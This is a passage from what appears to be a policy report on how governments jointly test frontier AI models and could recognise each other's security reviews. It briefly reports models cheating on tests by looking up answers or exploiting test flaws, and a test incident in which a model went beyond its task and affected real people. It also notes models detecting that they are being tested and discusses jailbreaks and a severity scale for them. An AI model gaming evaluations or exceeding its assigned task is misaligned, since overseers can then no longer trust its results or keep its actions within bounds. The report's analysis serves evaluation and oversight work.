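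A newer estimate looks larger but is less informative about fragmentation. The OECD (2026) calculates that comprehensive reforms could cut the annual cost of trading services by about $1.6 trillion, or 18.6 per cent of the value of that trade. It scores how restrictive each country's rules are, then uses a gravity model to estimate how those rules affect trade costs. A gravity model predicts trade between two countries mainly from the size of their economies and the distance between them, which lets economists estimate how much barriers reduce it. But the scores measure how strict the rules are, not how much they differ between countries, so the estimated cost would be high even if every country adopted the same harsh rule.

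None of these estimates applies directly to AI security tests, because data rules usually make a service more expensive or slower, while a security block can stop all sales overnight and then be lifted 18 days later. A more direct measure would compare what several governments decided about the same model, how long each took and whether the developer had to change anything. Cihon and colleagues proposed something similar in 2020. They suggested regularly monitoring whether institutions' rules conflict and whether the institutions coordinate and fill gaps.

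### What variety is good for

Cihon and colleagues use the history of trade and environmental agreements to assess the case for a central AI body. They argue that it could save money and give weaker states a single place to be heard, but that it would be slow to create and hard to repair, and they do not conclude that the world needs one. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. In 1947, 19 countries negotiated a round of tariff cuts in eight months, while the round that began in 1986, with 125 parties, took 91 months. A hacking threshold that took even one year to agree would be out of date by the time it was adopted, since open-weight models have recently trailed the best closed ones by only a few months.

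A central body also has to choose between wide membership and strict rules. Negotiators weakened the Paris climate agreement so that the United States could join without a Senate vote, and the United States later left. A central body that fails but survives can block a better one, which the paper calls "a fate worse than fragmentation". Industry capture is a risk whether authority is centralised or scattered, because lobbyists can focus on a single central body, while only the richest can afford to lobby many separate ones.

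These comparisons concern treaties and organisations, which are much harder to set up and change than a shared test. Governments can agree on a set of tasks without founding anything, and can replace the tasks every few months. But the paper's point about resilience also applies to tests. A scattered system fails completely only if all its parts fail at once, and separate tests had this same advantage in the last row of the ten-country example.

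Separate testing also lets countries experiment. Singapore runs a programme that matches companies with outside testers to examine specific problems, such as discrimination in hiring. Tanner and colleagues report that demand was strong enough for Singapore to add an accreditation scheme for the testers. Other governments can wait to see whether this works before copying it, but only if somebody publishes the results. Participants in the same discussion worried that harmonised rules would sink to the lowest standard everyone could accept, and wanted countries to be free to set a higher one.

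The Tony Blair Institute says that AI risks vary between cultures, so one country cannot simply copy another's rules. This is convincing for hateful content or hiring, but less so for hacking, because a flaw in a widely used browser is the same in Nairobi and Oslo. Local testers can still help with hacking risks, because a safeguard trained mostly on English may fail when the request is in Swahili, and a foreign institute may not think to test that.

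The Carnegie Endowment (2024) expected some fragmentation to be inevitable, and Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, prefer a network of institutions to a single one. A network is reasonable as long as its members share what they find.

The ten countries could use both kinds of test. If each added its own test to the shared one and kept its veto, at least one of them would block a safe model about 42 per cent of the time, slightly more often than before. They could instead block a model only when the shared test or at least three national tests flagged it. If all the errors were independent, they would then miss about 0.2 per cent of dangerous models and wrongly block about 4 per cent of safe ones. If the national tests had the correlation of 0.5 described earlier, those figures would rise to about 3 and 6 per cent. Even then, they would miss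 far fewer dangerous models than with the shared test alone, but would wrongly block twice as many safe ones.

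## How far do governments already test AI models together?

Governments already run some joint tests of AI models, mostly to improve their testing methods. None of these tests determines whether a model may be sold. The widest arrangement is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). Its ten members, which do not include China, are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

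The Network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Shortly before its first meeting, in San Francisco, Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) urged members to seek consensus on safety frameworks, the documents in which AI companies set out how they will handle dangerous abilities (*Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*). After talks in San Diego in late 2025, the members dropped "safety" from the name, committed to the science of measurement and made the UK their coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. This narrower aim probably helped to keep the group together, because governments that disagree about regulation can still agree on how to run a test.

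### Three joint exercises

The first joint exercise of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, in November 2024, used Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. Each team could therefore test the same weights without asking Meta for access. Testers from the United States, Britain and Singapore led the exercise and examined the model's academic knowledge, its performance in several languages and its tendency to invent facts when answering from a supplied text. The Network called the exercise a proof of concept, meant to explore questions of method rather than to produce new safety results.

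In February 2025, Singapore led a second exercise to test whether safeguards work equally well in different languages. Testers gave two open-weight models more than 6,000 newly translated prompts in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. An AI model and human reviewers both graded the answers. The strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm, but so did the reliability of the automatic grader. Some of the apparent differences between languages may therefore come from the grading or from clumsy translation.

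A third exercise, later in 2025, covered agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks by themselves. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led those on hacking. The participants again focused on how to run such tests, not on how the models scored. The published lists of participants in the second and third exercises do not include the United States.

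### The American and British tests

Joint testing before release has mostly involved the United States and Britain. The two countries' AI institutes signed a memorandum of understanding in April 2024, and Britain's AI Security Institute wrote that they had begun testing jointly. They published their first joint report that November, on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and another in December on OpenAI's o1. Both companies gave the institutes access to the models before release.

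In these reports, "joint" meant that each team ran its own tests and compared notes with the other. Two competent teams can still rank a model differently, as these did with Claude. It solved 13 of the American team's 40 public hacking challenges, one fewer than the best comparison model. On the British team's "apprentice-level" challenges, it solved 36 per cent, while the best comparison model solved 29 per cent. Both gaps are too small to mean much, and the teams used different tasks.

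In 2025 the two institutes divided the work on some OpenAI products. According to OpenAI, the American institute found two previously unknown security flaws in its ChatGPT Agent, and the British one tested its safeguards against biological misuse. Together, the flaws let an attacker take over a user's session about half the time. The July 2026 assessment of Kimi K3 was closer to a joint test, with a shared method and joint findings. Moonshot had already launched that model, so the testers did not need permission for early access.

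### Why two teams can get different scores

Two governments could test the same model on the same hacking tasks, report success rates of 20 per cent and 89 per cent, and both be right. Suppose the model has a 20 per cent chance of solving each task on any one attempt. A team that allows one attempt per task will report about 20 per cent, while a team that allows ten independent attempts and counts any success will report about 89 per cent (1 − 0.8<sup>10</sup>). The higher figure is more relevant when an attacker can keep trying unnoticed, and the lower one when the first failure sets off an alarm.

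Prompts cause a similar problem. The Network's first guidance document, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), therefore separates how a model produces its answers from how testers grade them. Testers who want to compare models should always grade them the same way, but they may need to prompt them differently, because wording that suits one model can lead them to underestimate another. Tools also affect scores, since a model that can run code and inspect the result will usually solve more hacking tasks than one that can only write text.

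Testers must also decide how much computing power to use. Models generally do better when they can reason for longer, and UK AISI has found that allowing more computing power raises success rates on hacking tasks. A poorly funded institute may therefore report that a model is less dangerous because it stopped the test sooner. The company that runs the model can affect the score too. Some providers store the weights less precisely to save memory, a technique called quantisation, and NAAIMES warns that the same model can have materially different abilities on different providers' servers.

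If developers train a model on the questions in a public test, it may score well without having the ability the test is meant to measure. Keeping the questions private reduces this risk, but it prevents other governments from checking the work. The Government of Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends that testers publish enough for others to understand and trust their results. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the Canadian institute still supports withholding sensitive details, such as biological datasets and jailbreak techniques. Two governments with secret tests could compare them by running both on the same open-weight model. If one test showed much greater capability than the other, the governments would know that the tests differed before they argued about a new model.

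Test conditions can also change from one month to the next. In a test that UK AISI reported on 4 August 2026, its staff asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. They had switched off the safeguards Anthropic uses on its general-release models and deliberately left internet access on, which was standard in their hacking tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the task and affected real people and organisations. UK AISI no longer allows internet access as standard. That is safer, but its newer scores are not strictly comparable with older ones, because a model with internet access can look things up. Safeguards also change, so a jailbreak that worked on Fable 5 on 11 June might have failed on 1 July, after Anthropic had trained a new filter.

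Finally, some differences are due only to chance. If two teams each draw 100 questions at random from a large pool and the model can answer 60 per cent of the pool, the two scores will differ by ten points or more about 17 per cent of the time.

### What the members have agreed on

The members published a first list of agreed practices and open questions in February 2026, and finished the fuller guidance in time for a meeting in Seoul in July. The guidance is mainly for independent testers who run existing tests and grade the answers by computer. NAAIMES recommends that they decide what to measure before they start, run each question several times and report the uncertainty. It also recommends that they record the model version, the provider, the prompts, the reasoning effort and whether safeguards were on, and that they read transcripts of the model's work, since models sometimes cheat by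 searching for the answers or exploiting a mistake in the test.

The guidance recommends that testers adjust their prompts on one set of questions and take the final score from another, since the prompts may otherwise work only on the questions used for practice. It suggests keeping 20 to 30 per cent of the questions for the final score, or about 25 in a test with 100 questions. If a model gets 60 per cent of those 25 right, the margin of error is roughly 19 percentage points either way. The members call the percentages a rule of thumb and acknowledge that the number of questions matters more than the percentage, so a small test may need new questions before anyone can follow this advice properly.

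The guidance omits most of what a government would need before blocking a model. The Australian Government's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* lists the exclusions, which include attacks on safeguards, tests of agents, expert assessments, studies of how much a model helps people, and the interpretation of results. The guidance therefore doesn't cover the 32-step simulated attack that British and American testers used on Kimi K3, which tested an agent, or Amazon's report on Fable 5, which concerned a safeguard. Many of its practices would still be useful for testing agents, and UK AISI says the members will work on agents next.

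The members also do not know how to measure whether a model has detected that it is being tested if its output doesn't mention it. They have not agreed whether running a version of a test with less computing power counts as good practice, or what a tester with little money should do first. The French institute suggests starting from the decision that the test will inform and asking which results would change it. For a national security veto, that would mean choosing the threshold before running the test.

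Even if governments agreed completely on test methods, test scores would not fully predict real harm. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* points out that safe tests cannot fully reproduce classified networks, advanced laboratories or real crises. In *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, Tiedrich (2026) nevertheless sees agreement emerging, even among countries that regulate AI differently, that better evaluation is urgent.

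### A common scale for jailbreaks

The June dispute over Fable 5 was partly an argument about how serious one jailbreak was, and the two sides had no common scale for it. In July Anthropic published an early draft of one, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS). Quartz (2026) reports that it was working on the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The draft rates a jailbreak on four criteria:

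| Criterion | What it measures | What scores low | What scores high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Nothing the attacker could not already do | Expert-level results with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many targets or kinds of attack it works on | A single vulnerability | Many different tasks |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much skill and effort a working attack takes | The attacker does most of the work | The model does most of the work |
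| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a secret kept by a trusted reporter | The technique is already public |

Testers add up a jailbreak's scores to place it at one of five levels: informational (CJS-0), low (CJS-1), medium (CJS-2), high (CJS-3) or critical (CJS-4). They can raise the level if they think the sum understates the danger, but they cannot lower it. Each level is supposed to be several times as serious as the one below.

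Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that let attackers take over servers. In its hypothetical, a researcher in December 2021 spends months finding a jailbreak that makes a model reveal the flaw before anyone else knows about it, and tells only the developer. The capability gain would be 4, the maximum, because no other tool could find the flaw. Discoverability would be 0, and so would breadth if the technique worked on nothing else. The total would depend on how easily somebody could turn the jailbreak into an attack. Testers could still raise the level, because Anthropic lists a new critical flaw in widely used software as a reason to do so. If the same jailbreak revealed Log4Shell today, the capability gain would be 0, because every scanner detects the flaw. A 0 on this criterion ends the scoring, so the jailbreak would be rated CJS-0.

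This makes sense as a measure of added danger, but to agree on a level, two governments would first have to agree on what attackers can already do, which changes quickly. A jailbreak of Mythos 5 that gave attackers a large advantage in June might have given them a much smaller one after Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November.

Officials might be wary of the scale, as Amazon's finding shows. If weaker models could do the same, as Anthropic says, the capability gain was probably 0 and the jailbreak was CJS-0. To rate it higher, officials would have had to show that the technique unlocked something more dangerous. That is a reasonable requirement when there is time for further testing, but it is hard to meet within hours.

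The scale also lets developers help write the standard by which governments may judge the developers' products. Anthropic has invited outside criticism and says the government gave feedback, but a public body such as CAISI or UK AISI would be a more credible owner. Scoring also still requires judgement. Security specialists have long rated ordinary software flaws from 0 to 10 under a system called CVSS, and studies have found that trained assessors often score the same flaw differently. The draft scale covers only hacking, so a jailbreak that helped someone make a biological weapon would need a separate scale.

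### The dispute over British access

Testers also need access to the model, and in September 2026 UK AISI began to lose it. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September for approved partners only. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that the company let American organisations test the model but declined to submit it to UK AISI. It was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release testing.

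British testers still had access to some new American models. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reports that in the same week the institute tested OpenAI's Astra, which OpenAI rates as "critical" for cybersecurity. The Cabinet Office said only that the institute continued to work closely with companies, including Anthropic. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reports that some people in Britain feared the US government would become the only reviewer of frontier models.

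On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). Two days before the report, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

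It is unclear whether the request led Anthropic to restrict access to Mythos 5.1. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) says that the White House "ordered" companies to stop sharing models and that Anthropic restricted access as a result. Other reports describe a request, and Politico said only that Anthropic appeared to have agreed. Anthropic's launch announcement said that the model was available only to "a set of U.S. organizations" and that the company was working with the government to include international partners. This suggests that the government was involved by 1 September, but it does not show who decided to restrict access.

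A senior American official gave Politico two reasons: the White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners, and it wanted to go first "because they're American companies". The official said going first was the policy for every new frontier model. President Trump has separately said that "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models, according to Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026).

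The security reason is plausible, since early access gives defenders time to make repairs. But UK AISI would test the model rather than use it to attack American networks, so the main risk was a leak of the model or the findings. The claim about a standing policy is harder to assess. It is consistent with the British test of Astra only if American officials had finished with that model first. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, notes that UK AISI has typically tested models before their public release.

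The British government argued that it needed to know what attackers might soon be able to do to British systems. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said that Britain should become "one of the hardest countries in the world to attack using artificial intelligence". The Americans could benefit from British testing too, as UK AISI had shown in June when it quickly built a jailbreak for Fable 5.

The White House reversed its position within three weeks, according to a Telegraph report on 11 October. Butcher writes that Narayan had lobbied privately for the change, which covered unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Speaking for Britain, Narayan publicly confirmed the next day that the country would keep its early access. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters report, says that representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic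 did not immediately respond to questions.

The reports leave out whether British testers will get a model at the same time as the Americans or only after them. Suppose the US government takes the full 30 days that its voluntary review allows and the company launches the model on day 31. If the British had to wait for the Americans to finish, they would still get the model but would have almost no time to test it before release.

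The episode shows that cooperation without a treaty is easy both to break and to repair. A few weeks of lobbying were apparently enough to restore it, and nobody had to amend an agreement or win a vote in Congress. But Britain had no right to notice, written reasons or an appeal, and the companies had good reason to please the government that had restricted two of Anthropic's models in June. A treaty could have promised Britain notice and reasons, though the United States would probably have insisted on an exception for national security, which was the ground for the request.

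*UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) reports that Narayan was "very confident" that Britain would be able to test the latest models. But he seemed to understand how weak the British position was. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

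## How would countries accept each other's AI security reviews?

In the autumn of 2026, Britain had to lobby to keep testing American models itself. Under mutual recognition, it could rely on an American review instead, and the United States could rely on a British one. How much control a government gives up depends on what it agrees to accept.

### Four levels of acceptance

Suppose Canadian testers have examined a new model and Japan wants to avoid repeating their work. Japan could accept anything from the Canadians' raw results to Canada's final decision:

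| What Japan accepts | What it gives up | What it still decides | Where this already happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw test data | Running the tests itself | What the results mean and whether to allow the model | Safety data on chemicals |
| A laboratory's competence | Inspecting the laboratory before using its reports | Which tests it needs and what score is good enough | Accredited testing laboratories |
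| A certificate | Judging whether the model meets the agreed standard | Whether meeting the standard is enough | Security certificates for IT products |
| A final decision | Its veto, except in an emergency | Very little about any single model | Cars approved in one EU country, which makers can sell in all of them |

A government gives up the least control when it accepts only another country's test data. Since 1981, members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, have had to accept each other's chemical safety data if a laboratory produced it using agreed methods and quality rules. Each country still decides whether to ban the chemical. The OECD estimates that this saves over €300 million a year, mainly because companies don't repeat the same studies in every market.

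### How much work would recognition save?

If ten countries each review the same twelve new models a year, they carry out 120 full reviews. If they accept each other's reviews, they need only 12, plus spot checks of the reviewers' work. Suppose other countries spot-check six of the twelve models, and each check takes a fifth of the work of a full review. The total is then equivalent to 13.2 full reviews, a saving of 89 per cent.

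If three of the twelve reviews were done badly, a random recheck of six models would include at least one of the bad reviews 91 per cent of the time. Rechecking only three would do so 62 per cent of the time. Spot checks can also miss faults, and if each recheck of a bad review had only a 50 per cent chance of finding the fault, six checks would catch at least one bad review 59 per cent of the time.

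Ten countries would need 45 bilateral agreements to recognise each other's reviews (10 × 9 ÷ 2), and an eleventh would have to sign ten more. One joint agreement would replace them all, but all ten governments would have to accept the same text. Two countries that already trust each other can move faster, so a joint agreement might well begin as a bilateral one.

These savings help explain why *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* lists model evaluations among the areas where international governance has strong benefits. The paper compares nine policy areas on four factors, including cross-border harm and differences in governments' capacity, and finds weaker or mixed benefits for data privacy and bias.

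### What security certificates show

The closest existing system to an AI security review is the Common Criteria, an international standard for testing IT products such as routers and smart cards. A developer pays an approved laboratory to test its product, and a national body checks the laboratory's work and issues a certificate. Members of the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, which dates from 1998, accept each other's certificates. The arrangement had 36 participants in August 2025, according to Common Criteria's *News and Events* page, and the sec-certs database *Common Criteria* holds 6,995 certification records.

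Members recognise each other's certificates only up to a certain assurance level. The standard has seven levels, from EAL1 to EAL7, which measure how thoroughly a laboratory examined a product, not how secure it is. In 2014 members lowered the general limit from EAL4 to EAL2, with an exception for products tested against detailed requirements that members had written together. They wanted results that another laboratory could reproduce, which is harder when a thorough examination depends on the tester's judgement.

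A smaller European group went further. BSI, Germany's cybersecurity agency, has recognised certificates up to EAL7 from some of its partners' national bodies. According to *One year of EUCC*, a blog post by the testing company atsec, the old national schemes could no longer issue new certificates from March 2026, which left a single European scheme.

AI testers could divide their work in a similar way. Many countries could accept scores from automated hacking tests that follow an agreed method, while a few close allies could also accept each other's expert judgements about how hard a safeguard is to break.

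The Common Criteria has lasted partly because it places few obligations on governments where security matters most. A member may refuse to recognise a certificate if the product will protect classified information. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Common Criteria* page warns even buyers making ordinary purchases not to judge risk by a certificate alone, and lists the vendor's reputation and country of origin among the other factors to consider. A similar exception in an AI agreement would be much more damaging, because national security is the main reason for reviewing frontier models.

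Security certification can also give many countries the same false confidence. In 2017 researchers discovered that a widely used family of chips from the German company Infineon generated weak encryption keys. The chips had passed demanding Common Criteria evaluations. Estonia, which used them in its national identity cards, had to suspend the digital certificates on about 760,000 cards.

### How the Boeing 737 MAX changed trust in aviation

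Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, countries recognise each other's airworthiness certificates if the issuing country's standards are at least as strict as an agreed minimum. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well each country supervises its aviation industry. ICAO cannot ground airlines, but countries with large markets can enforce its standards. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) explains that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can bar a country's airlines if it finds that the country's oversight falls short.

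The manufacturer's home regulator does most of the safety review for a new aircraft, and other regulators check selected points before they accept the design. Europe's regulator, EASA, relied largely on the FAA's review when it accepted the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017. But the FAA had delegated much of the checking to Boeing's own employees, and FAA staff did not fully understand the plane's new flight-control software. That software pushed down the noses of two aircraft, which crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

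China grounded the MAX the day after the second crash, and the EU did so a day later. The FAA did not ground it until 13 March, three days after the crash. Recognition had therefore left other countries the power to act in an emergency, and they were right to use it before the home regulator agreed.

EASA then did its own review of the changes to the aircraft and flew its own tests. It cleared the MAX in January 2021, ten weeks after the FAA. Canada added its own requirement that pilots have a way to silence a distracting false alarm. Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with the MAX until January 2023. EASA still relies on much of the FAA's work, but it now looks more closely at changes that could cause a crash.

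EASA could do this because it already employed engineers who certify Airbus aircraft. A country that had dismissed its experts to save money would have had to keep trusting the FAA or ground the MAX indefinitely. The 89 per cent saving in the example above is therefore too optimistic, because at least a few members would have to keep enough staff to do a full review themselves when they stop trusting another member's.

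### One audit for five medical regulators

Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States run the Medical Device Single Audit Program, which has operated fully since 2017. An approved private organisation does a single audit of each manufacturer against an international quality standard and each country's extra requirements, and all five regulators can use the report. The audits follow a three-year cycle with yearly visits. If the auditors find a threat to public health or suspect fraud, they must tell the regulators within five working days.

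The five governments use the report differently. Canada has required it for most devices since 2019. The United States accepts it in place of routine inspections but can still send its own inspectors when it suspects a problem. None of them has agreed to approve a device because another country did. The audit covers how a company designs, makes and monitors its products, and each regulator still decides whether a new heart valve is safe enough to sell.

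This may be the best model for a first AI agreement. One team could inspect how a developer protects its weights, investigates jailbreaks and reports incidents, and ten governments could use the team's report. Those practices change more slowly than the models, so the report would stay useful after the next release. The report would not show whether a particular model can help someone attack a hospital, so governments would still need security evaluations of individual models.

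### Certifying countries instead of models

Trager and colleagues would extend the aviation approach to AI. Their plan has three parts:

- A new International AI Organization would set minimum standards with national regulators.
- It would certify countries, not companies or models, by checking whether each has adopted the standards and can enforce them.
- Certified countries would refuse to import goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified ones, and could also refuse to sell them advanced chips.

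National regulators would continue to inspect their own companies, so a laboratory would not have to show its secrets to foreign officials. Trager and colleagues give the example of licences for developing models that use more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a tenth of the EU's present threshold for systemic risk. To qualify, countries might also have to write the trade restrictions into their own laws. Penalties for a rule-breaker would then apply automatically unless governments acted together to prevent them.

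The paper cites the Financial Action Task Force, which assesses countries' controls on money laundering in a similar way. According to the paper, 76 per cent of countries complied with the task force's recommendations in 2022, up from 36 per cent ten years earlier. This is encouraging evidence that such pressure changes laws, but not that it reduces money laundering.

The import ban is the weakest part of the plan. A customs officer can see which airline owns a plane but not which model wrote the software inside a washing machine. Developers can also copy weights and remove signs of their origin. The ban would work better against hosted models sold openly by known companies, whose origin is easy to establish. Another danger, which Trager and colleagues acknowledge, is that one important country's departure could set off a chain of others.

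### Two routes through existing institutions

Under Article 39 of the EU's AI Act, a testing body in a country that has an agreement with the EU may carry out conformity assessments if it meets the same requirements as a European body or equivalent ones. A Canadian laboratory could, for example, certify a face recognition system for sale in Europe. However, these assessments apply only to certain "high-risk" systems. The European Commission evaluates frontier models itself. It could invite British testers to help, but Article 39 would not require it to accept their conclusions.

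Rasser, who proposes an independent American review agency, suggests that allies first recognise each other's security evaluations, then agree on common test standards, and align their export controls only in the long run. They would start with the International Network for testing bodies and add India, Israel, the Netherlands and Taiwan. Rasser argues that allies have good reason to join because most of the frontier models they use are American, and most of their own testing bodies lack the necessary access, computing power and staff with security clearances.

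These steps seem to be in the wrong order. Countries had the Common Criteria before they began to recognise certificates based on it, and in 2014 they narrowed recognition where their tests were not standardised enough. AI testers still disagree about basic matters such as how many attempts a model should get. Recognition would be safer if it started with the few tests that testers already agree on. Rasser is more convincing on export controls, which governments guard most closely and should probably leave until last.

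### What became of the trusted partner talks?

The June order gave allies a more urgent reason to negotiate. At the G7 summit in Évian, France, officials discussed a plan to give "trusted partners" access to advanced American models. They mostly discussed it with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick around the opening dinner on 15 June, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*. One diplomat said the partners could be countries or companies. Before the order, Anthropic had given selected organisations in more than 15 countries access to Mythos.

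Two days later, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen told the summit that it was in both sides' interest for their citizens and companies to "safely use the best AI models" (Hürriyet Daily News, *EU chief says Europe, US need to be 'strong partners in AI'*). Washington had still made no commitment by 22 June (Chandler, 2026, *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Withdrawal Underscores Importance and Difficulty of ‘sovereign AI’ Strategies*).

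The United States instead offered a broader and vaguer one-page draft declaration on an EU–US AI partnership. American media described it on 25 June, in reports summarised by 李 in *美国据称寻求与欧盟建立AI伙伴关系，聚焦监管协调与供应链安全*. The draft called for "pro-innovation" regulation, cooperation on developing and exporting AI technology, and joint efforts to encourage investment. Some EU governments worried that Washington would use it to promote American AI products. The EU joined Pax Silica, the American-led supply chain alliance, at about the same time.

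Reiners wrote in October that American controls on frontier models had "only tightened" since the summit. That is hard to accept, because Commerce removed its controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June. Reiners also wrote that the EU still had no guarantee of access to American models, even an informal one. This still seems true, since nobody has announced a right to keep the access the EU had gained by September.

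By November the talks had moved on to another American plan, which would turn Pax Silica into a wider economic security pact. Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reported that EU governments objected to vague definitions, the term "superintelligence" and possible limits on their freedom to regulate. The trusted partner idea seems to have faded without a formal refusal.

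In the version of the scheme that diplomats described, the United States would have chosen who received its models, and there was no suggestion that it would accept a European review in return. Even if the scheme had succeeded, it would not have been mutual recognition. A trusted partner would have been exempt from the American veto, but Washington could presumably have withdrawn that exemption.

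### One model, ten countries and an emergency

Suppose ten countries, including Canada, Japan, Germany and France, have a recognition agreement to accept each other's certificates, and a Canadian company has finished a new hosted model.

1. **Days 1 to 30:** Canada's institute leads the review. The members draw a second reviewer by lot, in this case Japan, so that Canada does not judge its own company alone.
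2. **Day 30:** The two institutes issue a certificate that names the exact version of the model, its safeguards, the test conditions and an expiry date. Details of any jailbreaks go only to the members' testing bodies.
3. **Days 31 to 37:** Other members can ask questions or run a spot check. Germany repeats part of the hacking test and gets similar results.
4. **Day 38:** The company launches the model in all ten countries.
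5. **Day 100:** French intelligence learns that criminals are using a new jailbreak to attack hospitals, and France blocks the model that afternoon.

An emergency clause would allow the block but require France to explain it. France might have 24 hours to tell the other members what it had done and what kind of danger it saw. Within 72 hours it would have to give its reasons, in enough detail for Canada and Japan to try the jailbreak themselves. Within 30 days it would submit a full written case to a small panel of security-cleared experts from other members. (The last two periods are the ones Rasser proposes for emergency reviews within the United States.)

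If the panel agreed with France, the certificate would be suspended everywhere until the company fixed the problem. If it disagreed, France could still keep its block, because no panel can overrule a sovereign government on its own territory. But the other members could then stop accepting French certificates, and French developers would lose their easy access to nine markets.

Trade law has a similar rule for goods. Under the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade, a country facing an urgent safety or national security problem can introduce a product rule without the usual advance notice. It must then immediately tell other members which products the rule covers and why it was urgent, and consider their comments.

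Most recognition agreements, however, restrict only what importing countries may do. They stop Japan from demanding a second test of a Canadian product, but they don't require Canada to keep selling it. The June order came from the exporting country, so an ordinary mutual recognition agreement would not have prevented it. The ten countries would also have to promise not to cut off other members' users from a certified model without following the emergency clause.

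Under that promise, the United States would have had to give its allies its reasons by 15 June and a full written case by 12 July. The block ended before 12 July, so the earlier, 72-hour deadline would have mattered far more. British testers had found a jailbreak of their own, and from the American reasons they could at least have learned whether the American evidence matched theirs.

Washington might refuse any limit on its export controls, even one that let it act first. But in exchange, American companies could sell in nine other countries without a separate security review in each. The clause would also protect Americans if they one day wanted to use other members' models.

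### Weak reviewers and captured ones

A country that accepts another's reviews assumes that the other's reviewers are about as good as its own, and establishing this can take years. In 1998 the EU and the United States agreed to rely on each other's inspections of medicine factories, but that part of the deal never really worked. They tried again in 2017. The US Food and Drug Administration then assessed each EU country's inspectors separately and did not approve the last country's until July 2019.

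AI institutes are newer, and their budgets vary widely. Members could test them by training a hidden dangerous ability into an open-weight model, giving every institute a copy and seeing which ones find it. An institute that failed could still accept other members' certificates but could not issue its own until it improved.

A skilled reviewer may also have the wrong incentives. When developers choose and pay their testers, as they do under the Common Criteria, a laboratory known for being difficult may lose customers. Governments face a similar conflict when they review their own national champions. If nine of the twelve models in the earlier example came from American companies and each model's home country led its review, American officials would conduct three-quarters of the reviews for all ten countries. A mistake in one of those reviews could affect every country that relied on it,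 as happened with the MAX.

Drawing the second reviewer by lot prevents both the company and its government from choosing a lenient one. Members could also charge developers a standard fee and pay the reviewing laboratory from a common fund. Trager and colleagues cite the Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber, as an example for the body that writes the standards. The council gives environmental, social and economic interests equal voting power, so companies can't outvote everyone else.

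### Evidence that a government won't share

The emergency clause depends on countries giving reasons, but France may have learned about the hospital attacks from a source it can't reveal. The International Atomic Energy Agency has faced the same problem with intelligence about secret nuclear programmes. Trager and colleagues describe how it began to consider such material after inspectors missed sites in Iraq before the 1991 Gulf War. The agency limited access to a few staff, made them sign confidentiality agreements and accepted private briefings for its director, but it kept its ability to check what governments told it. A panel for AI could work similarly, though France would probably still hold some evidence back.

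A jailbreak is easier to share than most intelligence. France can give other testers the technique without revealing how it learned of it, and they can test whether it works. Evidence about who is using the jailbreak is more sensitive. The panel could therefore require full proof that the danger exists but accept less detail about the attackers.

Secret rules are a harder problem than secret evidence. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) leaves national security out of its comparison because governments often regulate it through unpublished instruments, and outsiders cannot tell whether a country has secret rules or none. A member country could publicly accept a certificate while secretly applying a stricter threshold. To recognise a result based on the classified American threshold, other countries would have to take it on trust. A workable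 agreement would need at least one published threshold, even if each government also kept private tests.

### Models that change after the review

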